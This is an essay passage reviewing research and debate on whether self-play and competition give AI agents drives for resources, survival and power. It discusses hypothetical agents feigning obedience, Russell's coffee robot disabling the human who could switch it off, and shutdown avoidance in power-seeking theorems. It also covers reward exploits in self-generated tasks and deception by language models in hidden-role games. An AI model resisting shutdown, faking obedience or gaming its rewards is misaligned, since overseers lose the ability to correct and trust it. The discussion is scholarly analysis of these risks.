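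Brown and Young's evidence comes from trained networks. For each agent, they scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The agents' choices thus formed a fairly consistent ranking, even though they had never had to choose between these objects in training. A defender of the habit view could reply that a network with a strong pull towards crosses and a weaker pull towards red would also produce a consistent ranking.

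Ngo and colleagues say a network has a goal if it represents outcomes and uses predictions about them to choose its actions. They cite partial evidence from programs trained to play games. One network that played Capture the Flag had a neuron that activated when an opponent took its flag, and AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts such as king safety. Both networks represented outcomes that mattered in their games, but this meets only the first condition, because a network can represent an outcome without planning to bring it about.

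The distinction affects how designers should expect an agent to behave when its environment changes. An agent with only a habit of running right will fail if the exit moves to the left, while one that pursues the exit will look for another way there. The key collectors were closer to the second kind, because they found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen. It is reasonable to say they had a goal, provided this doesn't imply that they knew what they were after.

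### What an opponent would change

Competition might have stopped the agent from following. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains by leading a follower to the wrong place, so following would soon stop earning reward. The expert bot had no such incentive, and its route was always correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a related idea by letting an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score. If a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent spends so long on keys that it opens only one chest, its regret is 2. The adversary would keep presenting mazes like this until the agent stopped wasting time on spare keys. In theory, an agent with low regret on every possible level can't be pursuing a goal that greatly reduces its reward on any of them.

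The method often worked. In a maze game where the cheese was in the top left corner in 99 per cent of levels, agents trained on random levels learned to go to the corner, while all the agents trained with an adversary learned to find the cheese. The game with keys and chests was harder. An adversary that could calculate the best possible score also helped there, but that calculation requires a special program for each game. Without one, the adversary had to use the best score the agent had achieved on a level. Agents seldom opened all the chests in mazes where chests were rare, so these mazes seemed to leave little room for improvement. As a result, agents trained with the more flexible of the two adversaries tested did worse than agents trained on random levels.

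In zero-sum self-play, the opponent gains by lowering the agent's reward, whether or not the agent could have done better. An opponent that could wall off the cheese would reduce the reward to zero and teach the agent nothing about what to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the worst-case reward can still produce goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little reward to any agent. The opponent in self-play is also a version of the same policy and may share its mistakes, as KataGo's copies did with rings of stones.

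Some correlations may also hold in every match. In a simple example from Shah and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It learned to collect shields and kept doing so after the monsters were gone. This was not self-play, because the monsters did not learn. But an agent trained by self-play always has an opponent, so it would have even less experience without one.

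Denying resources to an opponent could be a similar case. In the food version of hide-and-seek, the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained, so keeping the seekers away from food helped the hiders in every game, and would have helped them more as the seekers improved. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to be more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward, and the prediction that competition gives agents a drive for resources depends on such correlations. Designers could break the correlation here by including games in which the hiders lose nothing when the seekers eat, but self-play alone would not produce such games. Nobody has reported whether the hiders would still push the seekers into a corner in those games.

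## Would competition breed drives for survival and resources? The argument from evolution

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety* argues that habits useful in almost any match, such as keeping resources from rivals, could turn into lasting motives. It compares this process to human evolution, which left people with drives that are hard to dislodge. Critics accept that evolution produces such drives but deny that AI systems have gone through anything like it. Self-play is an awkward case for both sides because its agents compete but do not reproduce.

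### From useful habit to lasting motive

Ngo was thinking of large simulated worlds full of agents, since programs that master Go or StarCraft do not seem to acquire very general skills. His first premise is that the reward function in such a world will not directly reward the most intelligent behaviour. General skills are hard to recognise and score, so developers would find it easier to reward gathering virtual food and let competition produce the skills.

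If so, developers also lose an obvious safeguard, which is to add a second reward function that penalises bad behaviour. It is unclear what counts as bad in a world that exists only to train the agents. Taking a rival's food, for example, might be the kind of competition the developers wanted.

Hide-and-seek supports this premise, since the agents learned to use ramps and boxes without being directly rewarded for it. But the food variants of the game are evidence against Ngo's further assumption that most behaviour will not be very sensitive to the particular reward function. When Baker and colleagues replaced the reward for hiding with one for keeping food from the seekers, the hiders learned to trap their opponents instead of sheltering from them. Behaviour might be less sensitive to the reward in richer environments, where many goals would require the same general skills.

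Ngo's second premise is that some behaviour helps in almost every situation, so training reinforces it throughout. He expects this to include gathering resources and building coalitions. The key collectors showed that a subgoal can persist after it stops being useful, but they had trained in mazes where keys were always scarce. In Gathering, agents attacked their rivals much less when apples were plentiful. Whether agents develop a drive for resources may therefore depend on how often resources are plentiful in the simulated world, which its designers control.

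The last premise concerns training the agent for a real job. People need only a few years of learning to do modern work that evolution never selected them for. Ngo expects a generally skilled agent to need similarly little extra training for a job such as running a company. Brief training takes little work to supervise, but it leaves little opportunity to change what the agent wants. Ngo thinks an agent that wants resources is more likely to feign obedience than to lose that motive, because pretending takes only one more inference.

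This is a guess about how networks learn, and training does not necessarily favour the change that is shortest to describe in words. The inference also requires an agent that knows it has developers, expects them to give it more power and can plan that far ahead. Nothing suggests that the agents in hide-and-seek or Gathering could do this, though a much more capable agent might do it easily. Brown and Young's maze agents kept old preferences through further training, but they did not pretend to have lost them.

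Ngo's argument also differs from Bostrom's in implying that the agent would keep collecting resources after they stop being useful, rather than lose interest in them.

### Teaching agents to obey

Ngo's remedy is to reward agents, during the long first phase of training, for obeying human instructions inside the simulated world. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that reward depends only on obedience. Some could require actions that people would oppose in real life. An agent that obeyed those too would be more likely to have learned to follow instructions in general.

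He also wants people to give the commands plainly and directly, so that the agents can understand whom they are obeying. He notes that evolution did not make humans pursue genetic fitness directly, because the concept was too abstract to motivate them.

One commenter on the essay objected that the remedy could fail in the same way as the job training. If the agents first learn to want survival and resources, they may then learn that obeying people is a good way to get both. By Ngo's own reasoning, agents should learn this more easily than they would learn a new goal.

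Ngo agreed that the concern was real but replied that timing could make a big difference. Training for a job might start 99 per cent of the way through the process, but obedience training could start after 20 per cent, when there has been less time to reinforce other motives. Instructions can also be chosen to counter those motives, which is much harder to arrange in the job of running a company.

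How well this reply works depends on what the agent loses by obeying. Suppose an agent is told to give away 10 units of food and then receives 50 for obeying. An agent that wants to hoard food would obey too, so training could not separate it from one that wants to follow instructions. To separate the two, some instructions would have to leave the agent with permanently less food. Designers can still reward obedience to those instructions, because reward in reinforcement learning is a number used in training and need not be anything the agent can store.

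Another commenter raised a problem caused by the competition itself. If agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would learn to distrust any instruction that departed from the exact format they knew, and might later distrust genuine instructions. The same commenter suggested that agents might obey only because they expected to die otherwise, and stop once they had left the simulation and the threat was gone. Ngo's essay reports no experiments on any of these possibilities.

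### Horns, elephants and a coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence does not bring a drive for power with it. They think people confuse the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that such systems can be intelligent without that instinct and serve whatever goals people give them.

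This reasoning is much less reassuring about agents trained by competition, because their training is a kind of selection that strengthens whatever beats an opponent. LeCun and Zador's own examples suggest that this matters. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Since the two sexes are presumably similar in intelligence but differ in what they can gain by competing, the same logic implies that an agent rewarded for defeating others might well learn to dominate.

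The elephants also fit the optimistic reading, since changing the competition should change the behaviour. Competition also does not always involve resources or survival in a sense that could carry over to the world. For example, a Go program captures stones but has no fuel to store or body to protect.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook argument that the article started. Stuart Russell objected that self-preservation doesn't require an instinct. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that disables the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off.

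With a reward of 1 for the coffee and a 1 per cent chance that the human intervenes, the robot expects 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, it earns the robot

1 − *c*

so any penalty above 0.01 makes leaving the human alone the better choice. Both men are right about this example. Russell's robot needs no drive for power to disable the human, and one extra term in the reward is enough to stop it.

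Zador and Russell disagreed about whether designers can find all the terms a reward function needs. Zador said that killing people would seldom be the robot's best plan, partly because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well protect its off switch with a force field. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. In the example, a robot that used a force field would earn the full reward of 1 without the penalty for pressing the button. The hiders got around their penalty in a similar way, by staying away from the walls and pushing the seekers with a long box.

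LeCun further argued that developers could add new terms to a machine's objective when unforeseen behaviour appeared, much as societies pass new laws for people. He also claimed that a machine built solely to stop a rogue one would beat it if both had similar computing resources. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as support for his own view, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and later had to replace it.

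The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, whereas Russell did not accept the remaining risk.

One of LeCun's replies is a good answer to Russell but does not address Ngo's argument. LeCun said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. That is true if survival is only an instrumental subgoal, but if long training had made survival a learned goal, the robot would still resist being turned off.

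Alexander Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, criticised the whole exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, published under the name TurnTrout. He said the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. The second question matters more for self-play, because training often produces policies that are far from optimal, as KataGo's losses showed.

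### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will evolve too. In their response, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich summarise him as arguing that natural selection will give AI systems the instincts for self-preservation, dominance and resource gathering typical of evolved creatures. If Hendrycks is right, LeCun and Zador's reassurance is only temporary.

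Boudry and Friederich answer that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders decide which individuals reproduce and can favour docility and obedience. Even fierce competition need not favour selfish machines if customers want obedient ones. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

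The comparison with breeding has two weaknesses when applied to self-play. First, breeders select for traits they can observe, and selecting agents this way would favour those that feigned obedience as well as those that were obedient. Second, breeders don't always want docile animals. People have bred dogs and cockerels to fight. Similarly, if a designer rewards an agent only for beating others, it will become more docile only if docility helps it win or another part of training rewards it.

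The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in a 2026 paper. In "breeder" scenarios, people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments (abstract in The Living Library, *Evolvable AI*). Boudry replied that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian process. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that he agrees with them about the threat from uncontrolled evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm.

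Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. They name replication, heredity, variation and selection as the elements of life that Müller and colleagues find in digital systems. Ordinary self-play, such as that used in hide-and-seek, has only a weak counterpart to each.

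| | Natural selection | Ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Organisms produce offspring | The training program copies one policy to serve as its own opponent |
| Heredity | Offspring inherit their parents' genes | The next version starts from the current network |
| Variation | Mutation and recombination | Random choices of action, and updates to the network |
| Selection | Some organisms leave more descendants than others | Training makes rewarded actions more probable |

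In hide-and-seek, the winner and the loser were copies of the same network. Training updated that network using the experience of both, and it then played again. The loser received a lower score, but no winning line of agents replaced a losing one. An agent that hoarded boxes could not pass them on either, because the next game began with a new arena.

A preference for survival also gains an agent little when games end on schedule. Every game of hide-and-seek stopped at a fixed time for both teams, so an agent could gain nothing by trying to prevent the end. If an agent could prolong a game in which it earned reward at every step, training would favour whatever kept the game going. Gathering gave agents a smaller incentive to stay in the game, because a tagged agent could collect no apples until it returned.

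Some forms of competitive training are closer to evolution. AlphaStar's league kept many agents at once, and a designer could go further by regularly replacing the weakest agents in a population with altered copies of the strongest. An agent's traits would then affect how many copies were made of it. People would still decide when to make the copies and how to score the agents, which is what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication.

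These differences are a serious problem for applying Hendrycks's argument directly to self-play. They weaken Ngo's argument less, because it requires only a motive that accompanies reward in match after match, not reproduction. But Ngo also uses evolution to support the claim that brief training cannot remove such a motive. Human drives became robust over a very long history in which bodies, brains and instincts evolved together. How long a motive lasts in a neural network depends on how the network stores it and on later training, so the human case provides little evidence about this.

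### Two agents in a maze

Even agents that don't compete for the same reward may interfere with each other. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) examined this in a small simulated maze with 31 open cells and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Harris and Suo gave the agents unrelated goals by drawing their reward functions independently at random, then measured how much each position was worth to each agent on average.

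Their measure builds on a definition by Turner and colleagues. For a single agent, the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can obtain from *s* onwards with its best policy, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average covers many possible reward functions. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

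Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and an agent can move to any of *n* states and stay there. It will choose the state with the highest reward, so its power is the average of the highest of *n* random numbers, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). Its power is 0.5 with one state to choose from, about 0.67 with two, and about 0.89 with eight. An agent has more power in this sense when it has more options, whatever its reward function.

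In the maze, the human agent first learned its policies as if there were no other agent. Harris and Suo then froze those policies and let the AI agent learn the best response to each. As in the attacks on KataGo, the frozen side could not adapt.

The human agent had less power when the AI agent had more options. In one comparison, with the human agent in the same position, its power was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction. The researchers repeated the calculation for every pair of positions and correlated the two agents' power. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

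| How far ahead the agents plan | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

With γ at 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1 per cent of an immediate one. Agents that planned only this far ahead clashed less when they could not share a cell, because standing next to each other left both with fewer options. Agents that planned further ahead clashed more under the same rule. The AI agent had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this blocking appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

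The result looks like the trapped seekers in hide-and-seek, where the discount factor γ was 0.998, but here no reward was given for hindering the other agent. It therefore supports the pessimistic reading on one point, that conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals. It adds little about zero-sum games, where the agents' goals are already opposed.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how Harris and Suo set up the rewards. Each reward function assigned a value to every combination of the two agents' positions, so the human agent's reward depended on where the AI agent stood even when neither could block the other. The human agent's frozen plans may also have worked better when the AI agent had few ways to move. Two people with unrelated goals often don't care about each other's exact location, and they can change their plans when someone gets in the way.

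The experiment also measured the value of positions and did not test for learned goals. An agent with a particular reward function would block the corridor only if doing so helped it earn reward. Averaging over random rewards shows that blocking is often useful, which is Bostrom's point, but it does not show whether an agent would come to value blocking for its own sake.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

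Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, roughly, keeping more options open is the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down or enter a room with two states, A and B, and stay in either. The three outcomes give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gives the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by entering the room. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally avoid being switched off, and conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

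The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this shows much about danger. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: power may be useful for many goals, many agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third describes an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

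He argues that the theorem does not establish the third claim, because "power" in it only means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. Avoiding shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but that doesn't show that agents will want anything dangerous.

Thorstad then replaces shutdown in the example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the best of the ten states is in Dreamland for 80 per cent of the possible rankings. Either most agents would go to Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix, or they would recognise that its states are all much the same. In the second case, counting states doesn't predict what agents will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

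Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the values an agent could have doesn't show which ones it will have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of criminal preferences he might have had without making any of them more likely. An agent's values depend on how it acquires them, and the theorem does not model training.

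Ngo identifies a kind of training, competition in a shared world, and gives a reason why it would favour a motive for gathering resources. Thorstad's objection to counting rewards therefore does not refute Ngo's argument. But Ngo still has to explain why the motive would become strong enough to override everything else the agent had learned to value. An agent might like having spare resources and still give them up when told to.

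Thorstad also doubts that goal misgeneralisation will be severe in advanced systems. He accepts that a simple agent may collect keys for their own sake, but expects broader training to reduce such errors. When he suggested to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, that it should collect keys and ignore the chests, the model explained why that would be a poor strategy. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can describe the right goal and still pursue another. It is also weak evidence about agents like the hiders, which learned by competition from random starting values and were never trained on text about what people want.

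In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad complained that such arguments treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. The self-play agents in this debate can be very good at one game, but none is wise enough to overpower humanity or has the general understanding that Ngo's later stages require. An agent with that understanding might also understand the moral reasons not to overpower humanity, but it would not necessarily act on them.

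Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. The hiders' choices illustrate the difficulty. Locking a box gave them control over it, while carrying it left them free to use it elsewhere, and which gave them more power depended on what the seekers could do.

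## Language models that train against themselves

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents and AlphaZero, which learned through play from random networks, a language model begins self-play already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it can already write programs, hold conversations and describe plans. Since at least 2024, researchers have used self-play to improve such models further, usually hoping to make them better at mathematics, coding or conversation rather than at a game. The earlier training makes the results harder to interpret, because it may be the source of a skill, or an alarming sentence about outwitting humans, that appears after self-play.

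### A model that sets its own problems

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding it for correct answers. People normally have to collect these problems, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model invent them. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one network as both a proposer, which writes coding problems, and a solver, which answers them.

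The proposer sees a few earlier problems and must write a different one, usually a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program to get the output, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The solver must then work out the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks the answer by running code, and training updates the shared network using the rewards from both roles. The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input.

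The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds twice, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds six times, the reward is 0.25. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right.

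One success in eight would pay best, at 0.875, but a problem that hard might also defeat the solver every time. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when *p* is about 0.26, so the proposer gets the most reward from problems the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time.

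The proposer and solver are partly opposed. Zhao and colleagues found that when one earned more reward, the other often earned less, but the game isn't zero-sum because an impossible problem benefits neither. The problems became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward has no term for either quality. The proposer also tended to write more convoluted code than the solver wrote for the same function. Convoluted code is harder to follow, so writing it was probably an instrumental subgoal.

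Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with about seven billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training problems were about code. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6 overall.

Little of the gain depended on rewarding the proposer. A related model scored 39.8 at the start and 46.8 after training in both roles. When the researchers still asked the model for problems but trained it only to solve them, it scored 45.4, making four fifths of the same gain. The system also started from a network that had already learned from human text and code. In its revised abstract, *Absolute Zero* claims only to do without external data from humans or other models.

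### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, this version wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers named this the "uh-oh moment". They write that the model occasionally produced concerning text, citing "several instances", and conclude that the method still needs oversight. In their discussion, they do not report how often this happened or any effect on the model's behaviour. They do not claim that the model had acquired a goal of its own.

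The words about machines fit the reward quite well. A proposer earns the most reward for problems the solver usually fails to solve, and the solver is itself a machine, so "outsmart" is a fair if dramatic description of the proposer's job. The mention of less intelligent humans is harder to explain this way, because no human took part in the game and the reward had nothing to do with humans.

The concerning passages are easier to explain as text inherited from the base model. Human writing includes many stories about machines that outwit people, and a model trained on such writing can produce similar lines without having any goal. Zhao and colleagues report these passages only from the Llama version, although the Qwen versions were trained with the same rewards. This suggests that the rewards alone were not enough to produce them.

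Training also scored the answer and its format, not whether the reasoning made sense, so odd text could survive as long as the answers were good. In another example, the Llama version had to predict the output of a program that checks whether "cookie" begins with "code". Its response included a made-up string, "codecandide", and reasoning that the check would succeed, but then gave the correct answer, False. Another of the trained models switched to Chinese partway through an English solution. Such loose reasoning is weak evidence of what the network is computing, and even weaker evidence of any goal it might be pursuing.

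Zhao and colleagues compared their self-play version of Llama with the original model and with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems from people. Researchers could give all three the same requests for problems and count how often each wrote about outsmarting humans. If the rates were similar, self-play would not be responsible. A higher rate after self-play would show that self-play had changed the model's writing, but a learned goal would also have to affect its choices. For example, a model asked for problems that the solver can easily follow might keep writing ones that fool the solver, even when these scored worse.

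Until someone runs such tests, inherited text is the better explanation. The passage is a reason to monitor these systems, but it is very weak evidence that competition gave one of them a goal.

### Surer answers or new abilities

Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether the Absolute Zero method teaches a model to do anything it could not already do. They gave models up to 2,048 attempts at the same problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts and slightly worse with many, though the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant.

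An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 50 per cent for one problem but lowers it to zero for the other. With a single attempt at each, the trained model solves 0.5 problems on average and the original 0.04. With 200 attempts, the original model's chance of solving each problem is

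1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so it solves 1.96 problems on average, while the trained model solves one.

Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mainly made the models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach. They argue that ordinary training on checkable answers has the same limit, because the Absolute Zero method is a version of that training in which the model supplies the problems. Self-play seemed to preserve more of the original model's range than ordinary training did, perhaps because the problems were more varied.

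Training also changed more of the self-play model's parameters. It left 46 per cent of them exactly as they were, compared with about 94 and 98 per cent in two models of the same size given ordinary training. These were publicly released models with different training histories, so the method may not account for the whole gap, and a larger change to the network doesn't imply a new goal.

The proposer kept making its problems harder as training went on, but the model's output became less varied, which leaves less for further training to select from. The researchers tried to improve the curriculum by rewarding the proposer most for problems with a success rate of one half, but accuracy fell by 2 per cent. Rising difficulty is therefore not enough to show open-ended growth. The experiments covered only models with three and seven billion parameters, and none based on Llama, so they cannot show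 where the "uh-oh" passage came from.

### Where new games come from

A model that writes its own problems has to draw on what it already knows, but a two-player game keeps producing new situations because each side has to respond to the other. SPIRAL, a 2025 method, has a language model play both sides of three text games written by people: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, and a trading game in which the players value resources differently. The rules of each game determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the play.

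Moving first is often an advantage, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that game and role (first or second player). Suppose the first player wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, that player's average score is 0.4, so training treats a win as 0.6 better than expected and a loss as 1.4 worse.

According to *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), practice at SPIRAL's games also improved general reasoning, but SPIRAL's developers identified the supply of new games as the limit on further progress. GameSmith uses language models to write more games. One model drafts the rules, and another turns them into code within a fixed template. The second model cannot edit the code that awards the win, so it cannot corrupt the reward. A model from a different family then programs the same rules independently, and the system discards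 the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. Starting from SPIRAL's three games, this process produced 26 new games and 336 variants in all.

Qwen3-32B first played these games against itself, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to imitate it. The smaller model then trained by playing against itself. Li and colleagues compared this with other kinds of training, using the average score on 13 reasoning tests.

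| Training of the smaller model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the larger model on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by its own self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and the smaller model's own self-play for the other 2.4. Most of the gain from imitation did not depend on games, since ordinary reasoning problems produced almost as much. But the wider choice of games added 1.9 points over SPIRAL's three games with the same amount of training text, and the improvement on other tasks grew with the number of game families.

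A language model can benefit from self-play without facing an opponent itself. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) let separate board-game programs play against themselves, then trained a language model on written accounts of the moves those programs had considered. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate at unfamiliar games rose from 15 to 45 per cent. A developer worried about what competition might do to a model's goals could train it this way and still obtain some of the skill that self-play produces.

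Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, returned to the idea of a model that sets its own tasks, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. In their system, the model writes whole environments as programs, including the rules, the scoring and a hint. It then plays each environment with and without the hint. As the designer of the environment, it earns

score with the hint − score without the hint

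If it scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer's reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the task is impossible even with the hint, or so easy that no hint is needed.

This reward may be flawed, because an environment that asks for a secret password revealed only in the hint would earn the designer the full reward of 1 and teach nothing useful. GameSmith avoids such problems by keeping the scoring code fixed, but SPADE's designer writes its own scoring code, so SPADE depends more on the checks around it. The training recipe includes measures against this kind of exploit.

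On eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, the largest SPADE model averaged 5.3 points more than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. SPADE also raised the largest model's scores on two tests of software tool use, by 5.7 and 13.9 points. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent stops improving once it has exhausted a fixed set, and they describe their system as a step towards open-ended self-improvement. The tasks grew more complex over at least 384 training steps.

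However, SPADE's designer drew on outside documents from a large collection of text. The researchers found that both these documents and a memory of earlier environments were critical to success. They argue that self-play without outside material cannot produce challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its mistakes.

These studies give fairly good evidence that gains transfer, since the tests differed from the training games. The evidence that models can keep improving indefinitely is much weaker. The smallest Absolute Zero model seemed to level off on tasks like those in its training, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving after 200 steps, so a larger starting network can delay the plateau. Further progress has depended on outside input, such as a stronger teacher, more games or fresh documents. Cyclic play was a problem for self-play in Go, but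 nobody had to keep supplying new games.

### Games that reward lying

Programs that check code reward only correct answers, but hidden-role games also reward deception, because some players can win only by concealing their roles. In Werewolf, for example, a few werewolves pose as villagers by day and kill a villager each night, while the villagers try to identify the werewolves and vote them out.

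Language models are evasive in such games even without being trained to play them. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors have to eliminate their crewmates without being caught. The players were copies of Llama 3.2 that were given the rules and their roles but had not been trained on the game. Another model classified their statements. Of the deceptive ones, 91.2 per cent were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk) and 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. No form of deception reliably predicted who won.

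Milkowski and Weninger suggest that ordinary safety training discourages false statements but does little to discourage vagueness. The labels are rough, since two people sorting a sample of 50 statements agreed on only 73 per cent. The study still shows that a trained agent's evasive talk need not come from competition.

Rewarding only victory proved an unreliable way to train a language model. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player among fixed opponents and teammates, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where hidden traitors sabotage missions, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A single reward at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remarks helped.

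A more specific reward worked better. When the researchers rewarded a model for working out which side each Avalon player was on, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. They describe another curve in this experiment as a placeholder until a run finishes, so their results are provisional.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with win-or-lose rewards. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns of winning players, which may have made the sparse reward easier to learn from. Reinforcement learning then raised its win rate against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, from 56.7 to 81.1 per cent in the three games used for training. In three other hidden-role games, its win rate rose from 39.7 to 54.4 per cent. However, a repeat of the same training ended at only 38.1 per cent in those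 games, and ten lighter runs averaged 45.8 per cent.

Most of this was not self-play. In the main experiment, one learning player and its frozen teammates played against Gemma. He and colleagues also had a single policy play both teams. After 40 updates, it won 68.6 per cent of the training games against Gemma without having practised against it. Near update 90, it collapsed into writing endless text, and it did so again after a restart. The findings about deception therefore come from competition against a fixed opponent and may not hold for self-play.

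The main model learned some cooperative behaviour. Villagers voted together more often, and players with secret information shared it more openly. Players also copied one another. In one game of Werewolf, the villager who can check other players' identities complained that two people were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the complaint word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. The reward did not specify copying, but copying helped the villagers agree on a vote.

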